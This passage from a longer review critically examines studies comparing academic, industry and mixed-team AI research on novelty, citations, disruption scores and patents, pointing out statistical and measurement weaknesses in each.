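The ratio of medians means little, because zero on this scale is just the score expected by chance. If the medians were 14 for academia and 5 for industry, the ratio would be 2.8. Adding ten points to every paper's score would change the medians to 24 and 15, lowering the ratio to 1.6 but leaving the gap unchanged. The test reported with the ratio seems to be an ordinary t-test, which compares averages rather than medians. The 21-point gap from the regression is a better summary, although it has no natural unit either.

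Liang and colleagues make another mistake in describing the regression. They write that mixed teams were the most novel before they added any controls, but in their table academic teams were ahead by 10.5 to 5.1. The mistake doesn't change the conclusion, because academic teams lead in every version of the model.

The paper also lists ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, under both machine learning and computer vision. This may be a misprint for another conference. If it isn't, the model may have compared some machine-learning papers with the wrong group, and the two subfields' intercepts differ by 15.5 points. The error would apply to both sectors' papers, so its effect on the gap between sectors is probably smaller, but nobody has checked.

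Liang and colleagues last revised the paper in September 2024 without correcting these problems. Daniel Acuna, the corresponding author, lists it only as a preprint on his CV, and no journal version appears to have been published.

### Mixed teams and the "industry bubble"

Liang and colleagues found that papers by mixed teams of academic and industry researchers were highly cited but much less novel than those by academic teams. Mixed teams might be expected to do well on both measures if universities supply unusual ideas and companies supply resources. The study then compared mixed-team papers by whether the first and last authors worked in academia or industry, since the first author usually does most of the work and the last author is often the senior researcher in charge.

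| First author | Last author | Highly cited papers | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | Industry | Most | Lower |
| Academia | Industry | Fewer | Lower |
| Industry | Academia | Fewer | Highest |
| Academia | Academia | Fewest | Second highest |

Papers with an academic last author were more novel, whichever sector the first author came from. This may be because the senior researcher chooses the problem, but the comparisons don't control for subfield or team size. The paper is again inconsistent about which teams were most novel. In the discussion, Liang and colleagues say it was teams with academics in both positions, but in their results, teams with an industry first author and an academic last author came first.

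Jee and Sohn, by contrast, found that collaborations between companies and universities or public research institutes scored higher than other papers on both novelty and conventionality. According to the reasoning of Uzzi and colleagues, this combination is best for a paper's later influence. The two studies used different collections of papers, since Jee and Sohn included journals, but neither tested whether this explains their different results. It is therefore unclear whether working with a company makes academic AI research less novel.

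Liang and colleagues also found that company teams cite one another more than expected, which they call an "industry bubble". Their measure compares company papers with all papers, to allow for the fact that everyone cites some groups more than others. Suppose 30 percent of the references in company papers go to company papers, compared with 20 percent across all papers. Suppose also that 60 percent go to academic papers, compared with 70 percent across all papers. The excess is then:

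(30 − 20) − (60 − 70) = 20 percentage points

Academic teams had a smaller excess, which Liang and colleagues interpret as a sign that academics know the research of both sectors. Topic could also explain the difference, since the measure doesn't control for it and companies that work on the same expensive systems have good reason to cite each other. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* also reports greater insularity among papers funded by the largest companies.

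Companies' tendency to cite one another probably doesn't explain most of industry's citation advantage, because companies write too few of the citing papers. In this example, 30 percent of the references in company papers go to other company papers. If companies wrote 8 percent of all papers, about their share in the language-processing collection, and reference lists were of similar length, these citations would make up 0.08 × 30 = 2.4 percent of all references. Company papers receive 20 percent of all references in the example, so only about an eighth of their citations would come from other company papers, and the rest would come from academic and mixed teams.

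### Two opposite results on disruption

Liang and colleagues report that company papers had an average disruption index 42.44 percent higher than academic papers did. They suggest that companies often propose new neural network designs that make older ones obsolete. Their list of the ten most disruptive papers includes some that fit this account, such as the one that introduced the Transformer.

The disruption result is the least secure of their main results. They tested citations and novelty in regressions with controls, but not disruption. In their data, machine-learning papers were the most disruptive, and data-mining and language-processing papers were less so. A sector could therefore have a higher average just because it published more in machine learning. They also report a t-statistic of 2.75 with a p-value below 0.001, but with about 21,850 papers the correct p-value is about 0.006.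 The difference is still unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the evidence is weaker than they report.

The year of publication may also matter. Liang and colleagues found that disruption rose sharply after 2010 for all types of team, but they don't specify which years their average covers. If companies wrote a larger share of the later papers, a comparison that pooled the years would favour them even if the sectors were equal within each year. The rise is surprising because in Li and colleagues' data on all fields, the share of papers with a positive disruption score fell from nearly half in 1965 to under 20 percent in 2020. Deep learning may have made AI an exception by replacing many older methods. But the most recent papers had also had little time to collect citations when Liang and colleagues took their data in late 2021.

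*Visibility Is Not Disruption*, a 2026 student project by Chow and Poon at the University of Hong Kong, examined 399,881 articles and preprints from 2010 to 2021 that OpenAlex labels as AI. Chow and Poon calculated each paper's citations and disruption over five years, ranked it against others from the same year, and estimated the chance of reaching the top tenth after statistical adjustment.

| Team | Chance of top tenth for citations | Chance of top tenth for disruption |
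|---|---|---|
| Academic | 9.4% | 10.3% |
| Mixed | 15.4% | 7.8% |
| Industry | 19.3% | 7.8% |

The two studies agree on citations but not on disruption. Chow and Poon's citation gap is even larger, with company papers about twice as likely as academic ones to be in the most-cited tenth. Academic papers, however, were about a third more likely than company papers to be highly disruptive, and mixed teams did no better than companies.

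The two studies may disagree partly because they use different statistics. Most disruption scores are close to zero, so a few very high ones can raise an average a lot. Suppose 10 of 100 academic papers score 0.05 and the rest score zero. Among 100 company papers, one scores 0.57, seven score 0.02 and the rest score zero. The company average is 0.0071, which is 42 percent higher than the academic average of 0.005. But if the cut-off for the top group is 0.02, 10 academic papers and only 8 company papers reach it. Both studies could therefore be right if companies produce a few extremely disruptive papers while academics more often produce fairly disruptive ones.

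The studies also cover different kinds of papers. Liang and colleagues chose well-known AI conferences, whereas OpenAlex also includes journal articles and preprints from many other places. Academic papers from an engineering journal may differ a lot from those at a leading AI conference. For example, they may have more missing references, which can produce a false score of 1. They may also cite more obscure work, which might be easier to displace than the Transformer, but Li and colleagues concluded from their data that obscure references do not inflate the index.

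The studies' results may also differ because of their controls. Liang and colleagues used none for disruption. Chow and Poon adjusted their figures but don't list the adjustments or give unadjusted figures in their summary, so it is unclear whether academia led before the adjustment. The five-year limit on citations could matter too, because a paper's disruption score can change as later work cites it.

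None of these explanations has been tested. A direct test would calculate both averages and top-tenth shares for all the papers in OpenAlex, then repeat both calculations using only papers from the conferences that Liang and colleagues used. Chow and Poon have published their processed data, so other researchers could do at least part of this.

For now, Chow and Poon's result seems the better guide to how often each sector produces highly disruptive papers, because they compared papers from the same year and adjusted for other differences. It also fits with a study by Jurowetzki and colleagues, summarised in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), which found that researchers' work was less disruptive after they moved to companies. But the adjustments are unclear, and Chow and Poon warn that the index doesn't directly measure quality or novelty. It would be premature to conclude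 that academia is more disruptive, and there is also little basis for claiming that industry is.

### Whether AI differs from other sciences

The academic lead on novelty could be specific to AI, or it could reflect how universities and companies work in general. *Unpacking novelty* (Shokhand, Kaushik and Mukherjee, 2024), a working paper from the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, compared 928,787 papers from 2017 across science, technology, engineering, mathematics and medicine. It used a version of Wang and colleagues' test for new pairs of cited journals, extended to conferences.

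By this test, 21.78 percent of university papers were novel, compared with 16.03 percent of industry papers. With controls for team size, the number of references and other differences, industry papers had about 22 percent lower odds of reaching a higher category of novelty. When Shokhand and colleagues also accounted for how much industry publishes in each field, the difference fell to about 11 percent. So roughly half of the gap that remained after the first controls came from the fields in which industry publishes.

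However, Shokhand and colleagues define industry very broadly. They count a paper as industry if even one author works outside a university or similar research institution, such as at a government body, bank or hospital. Most of the AI studies count hospitals as academic and put mixed teams in a separate group. A paper by a professor and a hospital doctor would therefore count as academic in those studies and as industry in this one. Shokhand and colleagues also give no separate result for AI. Their study suggests that universities tend to produce more novel research in science generally, but it can't show whether the gap between universities and companies is larger or smaller in AI.

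One exception is a study by Evans (2010) of 18,359 papers on a small plant that biologists often use in experiments. Evans argued that industry scientists favoured more novel and theoretically unexpected research than university scientists did. Company scientists may come across problems that academic theories don't cover, which could lead them to combine ideas in unusual ways.

The working paper also found less novelty in fields where industry publishes more, but this result has not held up well. In *The field factor* (2026), Kaushik and the same two colleagues studied 11.1 million papers from 2000 to 2014. They found that a larger industry share went with more novelty and a wider range of combinations, though the combinations were less distant from one another. A field with many company papers could thus have plenty of new combinations but fewer that join very different areas. These findings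 describe whole fields, so they can't show which sector wrote the more novel papers within them.

The citation advantage that companies have in AI looks unusual. Liang and colleagues mention a study of Italian science from 2010 to 2017 in which papers by company researchers alone had less impact than papers by academics alone, the reverse of the order in AI. Collaborations had the most impact in both cases. Research from one country can't establish a rule for all of science, but it suggests that companies don't have this advantage in every field.

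### Why unusual academic papers might attract fewer citations

Academic AI papers are more novel on average and less cited on average. It would be easy to conclude that AI researchers ignore unusual work, but that doesn't follow. Suppose highly novel papers are more likely than other papers to be highly cited in both sectors, and companies have an advantage for some other reason:

| Sector | Share of papers that are highly novel | Highly cited among novel papers | Highly cited among other papers | Highly cited overall |
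|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academia | 20% | 12% | 8% | 8.8% |
| Industry | 10% | 20% | 16% | 16.4% |

In this example, academic papers are more novel and less cited than industry papers, although novelty increases a paper's citations in both sectors. A study would have to compare unusual and ordinary papers within the same sector to find out whether novelty itself reduces citations. Liang and colleagues don't report that comparison, but they do list papers that scored well on both novelty and citations. These include the papers that introduced U-Net, a method for analysing medical images, and generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images. Both came from universities, so unusual academic work can be highly cited.

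Company papers could attract more citations for reasons unrelated to novelty. Liang and colleagues point to companies' data, computing power and staff, and suggest that people may cite large companies because their work seems more reliable. Selection could also matter, because a university group may publish every reasonable result so that its students have papers, while a company can choose to publish only the work it expects to attract attention. Company papers would then have more citations on average even if the two sectors did equally good research.

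If unusual work really is penalised, the speed of the field could be one reason. In other sciences, novel papers often take years to gain readers. Liang and colleagues suggest that an AI paper may be out of date by then, so a paper that people overlook at first never catches up. They found that the academic disadvantage in citations did not shrink as papers got older, which fits this idea. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* mentions earlier evidence that language-processing papers published since 2015 increasingly cite recent work over older work. But the disadvantage would also persist if academic papers had a smaller audience, so this evidence can't distinguish between the two explanations.

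Many of the papers with the highest novelty scores may have a smaller audience. A paper that uses a standard neural network to recommend crops may help agricultural researchers without giving other AI researchers anything new to build on. Among 136,831 papers with at least 500 citations, Li and colleagues found that the more atypical a paper was, the less its topic resembled that of its most important references. An unusual paper may therefore have fewer researchers working on the same problem who would need to cite it.

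Liang and colleagues also suggest that academic work may have indirect influence that ordinary citation counts miss. Suppose a university paper introduces an unusual training method and receives 15 citations, one of them from a company paper that turns the method into popular software. If 5,000 later papers cite only the company paper, the university paper still has only 15. Measures that give more weight to citations from influential papers would give the university more credit, but Liang and colleagues left that analysis for future work.

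In *Using the Disruptive Index to Benchmark Innovation in AI Research*, another University of Hong Kong student project, Lau and Lau studied 16,202 papers from four leading AI conferences between 2020 and 2024. They found a small set with few citations but very high disruption scores, and they think these papers are likely to influence the field before they become widely known.

That interpretation is doubtful because one of their charts uses a version of the index that leaves out group C, the works that cite a paper's references but not the paper itself. In this version, a paper with only three citations can score 1 if none of the three citing works also cites its references, however many other researchers ignored it. The newest papers also had at most about two years to collect citations. Following the same papers for another five years would show whether other researchers had started to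 cite them.

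## A text comparison of language-processing papers and patents

The citation studies cover only papers, but companies disclose much of their work in patents. Zhao and colleagues scored the novelty of papers and patents in natural language processing, a branch of AI, by the technical terms in them. They concluded that academia produces more novel work than industry, especially in patents, but their figures support a weaker claim. Academic and company papers scored almost the same on average. Academic patents scored moderately higher than company patents, but it's unclear how well the score measures novelty in patents.

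### The documents and their terms

The papers come from ACL, EMNLP and NAACL, three leading conferences on language processing. Academic teams wrote most of the papers, while companies applied for most of the US patents. Only 470 of the 25,305 patents came from academia and 71 from mixed teams.

Zhao and colleagues trained separate software models to find the terms in papers and in patents, because the two differ so much in style. The method for papers came from an earlier project in which five language-processing researchers marked the methods, tools, datasets and metrics in 50 papers by hand. For the patents, Zhao and colleagues corrected a model's labels and added terms that rarely appear in papers, such as "storage medium". After merging different spellings of the same term, they had 37,236 different terms from the papers but only 9,523 from the patents, although there were more patents.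 A typical paper contained about 35 terms and a typical patent about 30.

A document's score is the share of its term pairs in which the two terms are unusually far apart in meaning. For example, *Exploring the relationship between team institutional composition and novelty in academic papers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study with two of the same authors, gave a score of 0.3316 to a 2020 paper about how computers name the colours of objects in pictures. The study's breakdown fits a paper with 20 terms, which make 190 pairs, 63 of them unusually distant (63 / 190 = 0.3316). Of those 63, 16 joined a method to a metric, 15 joined a method to a dataset and 14 joined two methods. Most papers in that study score between 0.1 and 0.2, so this one was easily in the top tenth.

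Before comparing the sectors, Zhao and colleagues dropped documents with fewer than five terms or a score of zero as outliers. They also left out individual inventors and institutions that were neither academic nor industrial. This left 16,295 papers and 20,934 patents. Judging by their rounded summary figures, about 420 of these patents were academic and about 50 were mixed.

Dropping the zeros is questionable, because a zero means only that a document contains no distant combinations. The exclusions removed only about 4 percent of the papers from the three groups, but the gap between the sectors' papers is so small that even this could matter. If 3 percent of academic papers scored zero and no company papers did, putting them back would erase the academic lead.

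### Papers

Academic papers had an average score of 0.1013, and company papers had 0.0987. When Zhao and colleagues adjusted for the year and the numbers of authors, institutions and terms, the gap was 0.002, which they could not distinguish from zero. Paper scores had a standard deviation of 0.06, so the gap was about 0.03 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen academic paper would score higher than a randomly chosen company paper about 51 times in 100. The data are compatible with a gap of up to about a tenth of a standard deviation, so academia may have a small lead that can't be confirmed with this sample.

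Academic papers were slightly more likely than company papers to be highly novel, meaning in the top tenth for their year. Without controls, their odds were 1.39 times as high, or about 10.5 percent of academic papers compared with 8 percent of company papers. With controls, the odds ratio was 1.23. If the sectors were equal, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 6 percent of the time, so the result is statistically significant at the loose 10 percent level but not at the usual 5 percent level.

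The small number of company papers is also a problem. The final sample had about 1,300, so about 100 of them were highly novel. If about 35 more had been highly novel, there would have been no gap before controls.

Zhao and colleagues also used quantile regression to compare the sectors at different points in the range of scores. The table shows how far academia was ahead after controls.

| Point in the range of scores | Academic lead, papers | Academic lead, patents |
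|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 0.002 (not significant) | 0.001 (not significant) |
| 50th percentile | 0.002 (not significant) | 0.016 (5% level) |
| 75th percentile | 0.004 (10% level) | 0.019 (1% level) |

They conclude from the results for papers that the sectors are alike in conventional research but academia has an obvious advantage in highly novel research. "Obvious" is too strong for a lead of 0.004, which is about 0.07 standard deviations and only marginally significant.

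Some of this pattern could come from how the score is calculated. A paper with 8 terms has 28 pairs, and one with 35 terms has 595. The share of distant pairs varies more by chance when there are fewer pairs, so papers with few terms are more likely to get very high or very low scores. In the regression, doubling the number of terms in a paper cut its odds of being highly novel by about 55 percent. Papers with more terms also had higher scores at the 25th percentile, no difference at the median and lower scores at the 75th, as one would expect if extra terms only narrowed the spread of scores.

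Zhao and colleagues explain the effect of extra terms with a theory that each additional component of an invention brings a smaller benefit. For papers, the arithmetic seems a simpler explanation. Their controls for the number of terms should remove most of the problem, but comparing each paper with others that have the same number of terms would be more reliable.

### Patents

Academia had a clearer lead in patents, with an average score of 0.1373 compared with 0.1146 for companies. The controls reduced the gap from about 0.022 to 0.013. Patent scores had a standard deviation of 0.07, so the remaining gap was about 0.19 standard deviations. If we again assume that scores follow a bell curve, an academic patent would score higher than a company patent about 55 times in 100.

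| Academia compared with industry | Papers | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, academia | 0.1013 | 0.1373 |
| Average score, industry | 0.0987 | 0.1146 |
| Gap with controls | 0.002 | 0.013 |
| Gap with controls, in standard deviations | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| Odds ratio for highly novel work, no controls | 1.39 | 2.14 |
| Odds ratio for highly novel work, with controls | 1.23 | 1.45 |

The odds ratio of 2.14 means that about 19 percent of academic patents were highly novel, compared with about 10 percent of company patents. At the ratio of 1.45, the academic figure would be about 14 percent. This smaller lead is statistically significant, but there are so few academic patents that the true odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 1.9.

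It's unclear which of these odds ratios is fairer. The number of terms was by far the strongest predictor in the model, and doubling it cut a patent's odds of being highly novel by about 73 percent. Academic patents may therefore have scored higher partly because they contained fewer terms, which is a good reason to control for the number of terms. But Zhao and colleagues also controlled for the number of subject codes that patent offices assigned to each patent. A patent that combines distant technologies tends to receive more codes, so this control may remove some real novelty along with the bias.

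Sector and year together explained only 0.5 percent of the variation in papers' novelty scores and 0.7 percent of the variation in patents' scores. Adding all the controls raised these figures to 0.9 and 6.4 percent. The sectors' average scores can still differ when the figures are this low, but a manager or funder could not use an author's sector to predict whether a particular document would be novel.

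### Comparing papers with patents

Zhao and colleagues present their method as a way to put papers and patents on one scale, and they used it to combine all 37,229 documents in a single regression. They first standardised the scores within each type of document by subtracting that type's average and dividing by its standard deviation. A paper's score of 0.16 became (0.16 − 0.10) / 0.06 = 1, and a patent's score of 0.19 also became (0.19 − 0.12) / 0.07 = 1. Both types then had an average of zero, so the combined results can't show whether patents are more novel than papers.

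The average original score was slightly higher for patents (0.12) than for papers (0.10), but this difference doesn't settle the question either. Zhao and colleagues counted the most distant tenth of pairs as novel, but they don't say whether they chose that tenth separately for each type of document. If they did, both averages would be near 0.10 whatever the documents contained.

In the combined regression, academic documents scored 0.08 standard deviations higher than company documents after controls and had 1.32 times the odds of being highly novel. Both figures average quite different results for papers and patents. If papers had three-quarters of the weight, as the sample sizes roughly imply, the average gap would be 0.75 × 0.03 + 0.25 × 0.19 = 0.07. About two-thirds of that would come from patents, where there are only about 420 academic documents. Academia has almost no lead in papers,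 so the combined figure gives a misleading impression of a modest lead throughout the field.

The data are better suited to testing whether the academic lead is larger in patents than in papers. The lead in average scores probably is larger in patents, since the difference between 0.19 for patents and 0.03 for papers is more than chance would usually produce. For highly novel work, the odds ratios of 1.45 and 1.23 are too imprecise to show whether the lead differs.

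### Combinations that involve datasets

Zhao and colleagues found that companies had an advantage in one respect. When they measured the average distance between different kinds of terms, pairs that included a dataset were further apart in company documents than in academic ones, for both papers and patents. They attribute this to companies' access to larger datasets, which could let their researchers try things that university researchers can't.

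The sectors differed less consistently in other combinations. Pairs of methods and metrics, which Zhao and colleagues regard as the main source of novelty in the field, were about equally distant in both sectors' papers. Academic papers had more distant pairs of tools and metrics. In patents, academia had more distant pairs of methods and metrics, while companies had more distant pairs of methods and tools.

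The advantage in datasets is more believable for papers than for patents. The most common datasets in the papers were real research resources, such as Wikipedia and the dictionary-like database WordNet. In the patents, the most common "datasets" were "emoji" (306 appearances), "email" (122) and "social media" (86). These are kinds of content a product might handle, and a patent can mention them without using an unusual dataset. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that datasets were rare in patents and that their software recognised them less well. They also base the comparison on trends in charts and report no statistical test.

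Chen and colleagues looked at a related question and did not find the same advantage. For the highly novel papers from each type of team, they calculated how much each kind of pair contributed to the novelty score. More of the novelty in company papers came from combining methods with tools, while more of the novelty in mixed-team papers came from combining methods with metrics. The sectors did not differ significantly in any combination with datasets. This doesn't directly contradict Zhao and colleagues, because a company could use more distant datasets without using datasets more often.

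### Why the scores may be inaccurate

The approach comes from biomedicine. Liu, Bu and colleagues (2020), in *Pandemics are catalysts of scientific novelty*, applied it to 98,981 papers about coronaviruses, using genes, diseases and proteins as the terms. Genes and proteins have specific names, so a distant pair of them may well reflect a new idea. Many terms in language processing are much more general, so a distant pair is harder to interpret.

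One difficulty is that terms of different kinds tend to be further apart in meaning than terms of the same kind. Zhao and colleagues found, for example, that two methods were closer than a method and a metric. A paper with 18 methods and 2 metrics has 18 × 2 = 36 method-metric pairs, while a paper with 14 methods and 6 metrics has 84, although both have 20 terms. The second paper could get a higher score just because its system was tested in more ways.

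Legal wording could distort the patent scores in a similar way. The most common terms in the patents include "computer system" (11,646 appearances), "storage medium" (10,413) and "user interface" (9,323), which give little indication of what someone invented. A patent with 10 technical terms has 45 pairs of terms, and if 9 of those pairs are distant, its score is 0.20. If its lawyer adds five standard terms for equipment, the total rises to 105 pairs. Of the 60 new pairs, 50 join an old term to a new one, and 10 join two new terms that are probably close in meaning. The score falls to (9 + 5) / 105 = 0.13 if 5 of the 50 are distant, but rises to (9 + 20) / 105 = 0.28 if 20 are.

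The invention is the same in all three versions, but the score varies by far more than the academic lead of 0.013. University and company patents may differ in wording as well as in content, so a difference in how often they use the standard terms could affect the comparison. Removing the most generic terms and recalculating the scores would be a simple way to check.

There is also a technical reason to doubt the distances. Zhao and colleagues used SciBERT, a language model that adds a marker to the start of any text. They took the model's output for this marker to represent the meaning of the whole term, then compared terms by cosine similarity. *Sentence-BERT* (2019) tested this procedure on BERT, the general-purpose model on which SciBERT's design is based. The procedure was worse at judging whether sentences had similar meanings than averaging word vectors from an older method, and the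 paper concludes that such outputs are unsuitable for cosine similarity. *BERT-JEPA* (2026) reports a similar problem with RoBERTa, another model based on BERT, which gave unrelated sentences similarities above 0.99.

The score depends only on which pairs are the most distant, so high similarities alone would not ruin it. But if almost all the distances fall in a narrow range, small differences unrelated to meaning could decide which pairs count as novel. Both tests used whole sentences and other models, so the problem may be smaller for short technical terms in SciBERT. Chen and colleagues used a different procedure, taking the numbers from a model they had already trained to recognise methods, tools, datasets and metrics.

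Comparisons with expert judgement would help show how serious these problems are, but Zhao and colleagues had none. In *Measuring the Novelty of Biomedical Papers* (2026), papers that experts had tagged as novel tended to score higher on another measure based on distances between terms. The atypicality score did less well on the same papers. These results are encouraging for the general approach, but they don't validate Zhao and colleagues' score, which uses different terms and a different model in another field.

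*State of the Art of Novelty Indicators* (Shibayama, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven other measures by asking researchers how novel their own work was, using a sample of 2,226 papers. The measures were related to the researchers' answers, but weakly. For the distance between a paper and earlier papers, one of the better measures, a rise of one standard deviation was associated with 33 percent higher odds that researchers called their paper novel. For rare combinations of cited journals, the odds were 17 percent higher. Researchers may exaggerate their own novelty, and the sample covered natural sciences, medicine and engineering. Still, the results suggest that such scores contain a lot of error and are safer for comparing large groups than for judging single documents, and the group of academic patents here, at about 420, is not very large.

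The choice of test also matters. According to *Beyond Pairwise Distance* (2026), new combinations of words did not significantly distinguish the biomedical papers that experts had recommended as novel, but new phrases and combinations of phrases did well at identifying papers that had won Nobel Prizes. Some AI conferences ask reviewers to rate novelty, and these ratings could serve as another test. But *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (2026) found that, among papers whose reviewers agreed on novelty at one such conference, a high or low rating matched the decision to accept or reject the paper at least 93 percent of the time. A measure that agrees with these ratings could therefore be detecting papers that reviewers liked rather than novel ones.

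### Novelty and citations within each sector

Zhao and colleagues compared highly novel papers with ordinary ones from the same sector, a comparison that Liang and colleagues did not report. Among 15,871 papers, the highly novel ones received fewer citations over five years than the others, both overall and among academic papers alone. The low citation rate of unusual academic work therefore can't be entirely due to companies having a larger audience or a better reputation.

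But this doesn't prove that other researchers penalised the papers for being novel, because the test compared the two groups without adjusting for subject or length. These conferences publish both short and full papers, and short papers have room for fewer terms, which makes an extreme score more likely. If short papers also attract fewer citations, they could produce this result even if researchers didn't penalise novelty.

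Highly novel patents, by contrast, received more citations from later patents, both overall and among company patents alone. Zhao and colleagues take this to mean that novel patents have more technological influence, while novel papers face a bias that delays their recognition. It could also mean that the score measures different qualities in papers and patents, because their vocabularies differ so much.

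### Whether collaboration raises novelty

Zhao and colleagues found that working with academia did little to make company papers more novel. Mixed teams had an average novelty score of 0.1015, almost the same as academic teams. After controls, their odds of writing a highly novel paper were only 6 percent higher than those of company teams, and the difference was not significant. Chen and colleagues, however, concluded that companies were more likely to publish novel papers when they worked with academics.

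The disagreement is surprising because both studies used papers from the same three conferences and scored them by the share of distant pairs. Chen and colleagues analysed 14,812 papers published between 1979 and 2021. The table shows roughly how many papers from each type of team were in the top tenth in each study, before controls for team size and other differences.

| Team | Zhao and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
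|---|---|---|
| Industry | 8% | 5% |
| Academia | 10.5% | 10% |
| Mixed | 9% | 11% |

The studies nearly agree on academic teams, but the gap between mixed and company teams was about 1 percentage point in one and 6 points in the other. With all their controls, Chen and colleagues still found that mixed teams scored 4.4 points higher than company teams, and academic teams 3.9 points higher. Mixed and academic teams therefore differed by only 0.5 points, so the results support the claim that purely company teams score low more strongly than the claim that collaboration brings out the best in both sectors. The share of variation explained in their regression table also falls when they add controls, which can't happen in an ordinary regression on the same papers, so the table contains at least one error.

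The difference in controls can't be the main reason the two studies disagree. Zhao and colleagues, unlike Chen and colleagues, adjusted for the number of terms, but they found no significant advantage for mixed teams even before making that adjustment. The years covered are also an unlikely cause, because few mixed papers appeared in the early years and adding year controls barely changed the mixed-team advantage that Chen and colleagues found.

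The different ways of turning terms into numbers may matter more. If only one of the models places a method far from a tool, the same paper could be highly novel in one study and ordinary in the other. The studies also selected papers differently, since Chen and colleagues left out single-author papers. Zhao and colleagues have released their data and code, so someone could score the same papers both ways and see whether the results for mixed teams still differ.

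The controls might also hide a benefit of collaboration. A mixed team must have at least two institutions, while many company teams have only one. Zhao and colleagues found that doubling the number of institutions raised a paper's odds of being highly novel by about 14 percent. Before controls, the advantage of mixed teams was about 17 percent, so most of it may come from having more institutions, whether or not they belong to different sectors. A company deciding whether to look for partners would count this as a benefit, but adjusting for the number of institutions removes it from the comparison.

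Zhao and colleagues cite Liang and colleagues to support their own result, and repeat the claim that mixed teams resemble company teams. The regression by Liang and colleagues does not support that claim for novelty. After controls, mixed teams were 7.5 points below academic teams and 13.4 points above company teams, so they were closer to academia. Jee and Sohn found that collaborations were more novel than other papers, which is even more favourable to mixed teams. Together, these studies make it likely that mixed teams write more novel papers than company teams, though perhaps only slightly. They don't show that mixed teams write more novel papers than academic teams.

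The patent results look more promising for collaboration but are based on very few cases. Mixed patents had the highest average score, 0.1427. With controls, they scored 0.022 higher than company patents, or about 0.31 standard deviations, a difference significant only at the 10 percent level. Without controls, their odds of being highly novel were twice those of company patents, and with controls they were 1.65 times as high.

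The second odds ratio is higher than the significant ratio of 1.45 for academic patents, but it isn't statistically significant because it is based on fewer patents. Only about nine of the roughly 50 mixed patents in the final sample were highly novel, so the true odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 3.3. Collaboration might therefore help a great deal or make no difference.

*Original but of low value*, a study of joint patents between science and industry, found that when companies had more experience of working with academic institutions, their joint patents were slightly less sophisticated and had less impact, but were worth more money. A novel patent is therefore not necessarily valuable, and what makes a partnership profitable may not make its inventions more original.

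Zhao and colleagues nevertheless recommend that governments subsidise joint patent applications and give them priority in review. About 50 patents in one narrow class are not enough to support that advice. It's also unclear whether collaboration made the inventions more novel. A company might turn to a university only when it has an unusual problem that its own staff can't solve. In that case, subsidies could increase the number of joint patents without making inventions more novel.

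## What AI patents show about universities and companies

The language-processing patents all carried a single US subject code, and very few of them came from academia. Larger collections are better evidence of who owns AI patents and how heavily later inventors draw on them. Companies own most AI patents, although research institutions own a substantial share in China. Across all technologies, university patents have tended to be cited more than company patents, but the evidence for AI is thinner and less consistent. These comparisons also depend on which patents count as AI and which inventions universities patent under their own names.

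### Which patents count as AI

*Measuring artificial intelligence* (Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of finding AI patents among US patents from 1990 to 2019. The first searches for keywords related to neural networks, robotics and language processing. The second looks for citations to scientific papers on AI. The third, from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), covers both hardware and software. The fourth, from the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), also tries to catch inventions in other fields that use AI.

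| Method | AI patents found | Share of patents found by any method |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 54,000 | 7% |
| WIPO | 159,000 | 22% |
| Citations to AI papers | 178,000 | 24% |
| USPTO | 595,000 | 81% |

Together the four methods identified 732,000 patents as AI, but only about 10,000 of them, or 1.37 percent, met all four definitions. That share could not have exceeded 7 percent because the keyword method found so few patents, but even among those, fewer than one in five met the other three definitions. AI made up 3 to 17 percent of US patents in 2019, depending on the method. The trend also depends on the method. AI patenting slowed in recent years according to the USPTO and citation methods but accelerated according to the other two.

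The choice of method could easily change a comparison of sectors. In *Reliance on Scientific Ideas in Patenting*, Arts and Melluso traced phrases from scientific papers into the text of US patents and found that university patents reused more of them. A method that identifies AI patents by their citations to papers will therefore probably favour universities. Suppose universities own 100 of 1,000 patents that use AI, and that 60 percent of the university patents and 20 percent of the company patents cite an AI paper. The citation method would find 60 university patents and 180 company patents, raising the university share from 10 to 25 percent. A method that counts hardware would probably favour electronics companies.

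Zhao and colleagues use another definition, a subject code that covers text handling in general, including editing and formatting. Some of their company patents may therefore involve little that an AI researcher would recognise as AI.

Software that classifies patents also makes mistakes. *AI Patents in the United States and China* (Fang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which only 40.5 percent of the patents that the USPTO's software labelled as AI were AI patents, and the software found only 37.5 percent of the true AI patents. The test may have been small, since these percentages are what would result if the software found 15 of 40 true AI patents and wrongly labelled 22 others.

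Fang and colleagues trained a newer language model on the USPTO's hand-labelled examples and raised the two figures to 97.0 and 91.3 percent. They tested it on examples set aside from the same collection, so it may do less well on borderline patents. The model's definition of AI is also broad, covering 21.2 percent of the US patents granted in 2023.

### Who owns AI patents

The ten largest owners of US AI patents in Fang and colleagues' data are all companies, led by IBM and Microsoft. Companies also fill the top ten in each of the seven subfields they analysed. In China, Tencent and Baidu own the most AI patents, but five of the top ten owners are universities, including Zhejiang and Tsinghua. Universities take six of the top ten places in machine learning but only one in language processing. These rankings don't show each sector's share of all patents, because they can miss a sector whose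 patents are spread over many small owners.

*Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* (Zeng, Wang and Sun, 2025) breaks down Chinese AI patent applications by type of applicant. Companies filed 70.65 percent, research institutions 21.94 percent, individuals 6.08 percent and government agencies 1.33 percent. Universities must be included in research institutions, since no other category fits them. These shares are averages across technical classes, so an application with three class codes counts three times. If universities' applications tend to have more codes than companies', the figures overstate the universities' share.

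*Owning the Intelligence* (2025) finds that organisations in the education sector made up less than 3 percent of applicants worldwide for AI patents granted between 2010 and 2023 but received more than 18 percent of the patents. The typical university applicant therefore has far more AI patents than the typical company applicant, which may have only one or two. Applicants in China received about half of the patents, so the worldwide figure may mainly reflect Chinese universities.

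In US language processing, academia's share was 1.9 percent. The contrast with China is too large to come from definitions alone, but it is weak evidence of where the more novel research happens. Fang and colleagues mention a common concern that subsidies and administrative targets push Chinese universities to file patents of little economic value. A US university with equally good research might publish it instead of patenting it.

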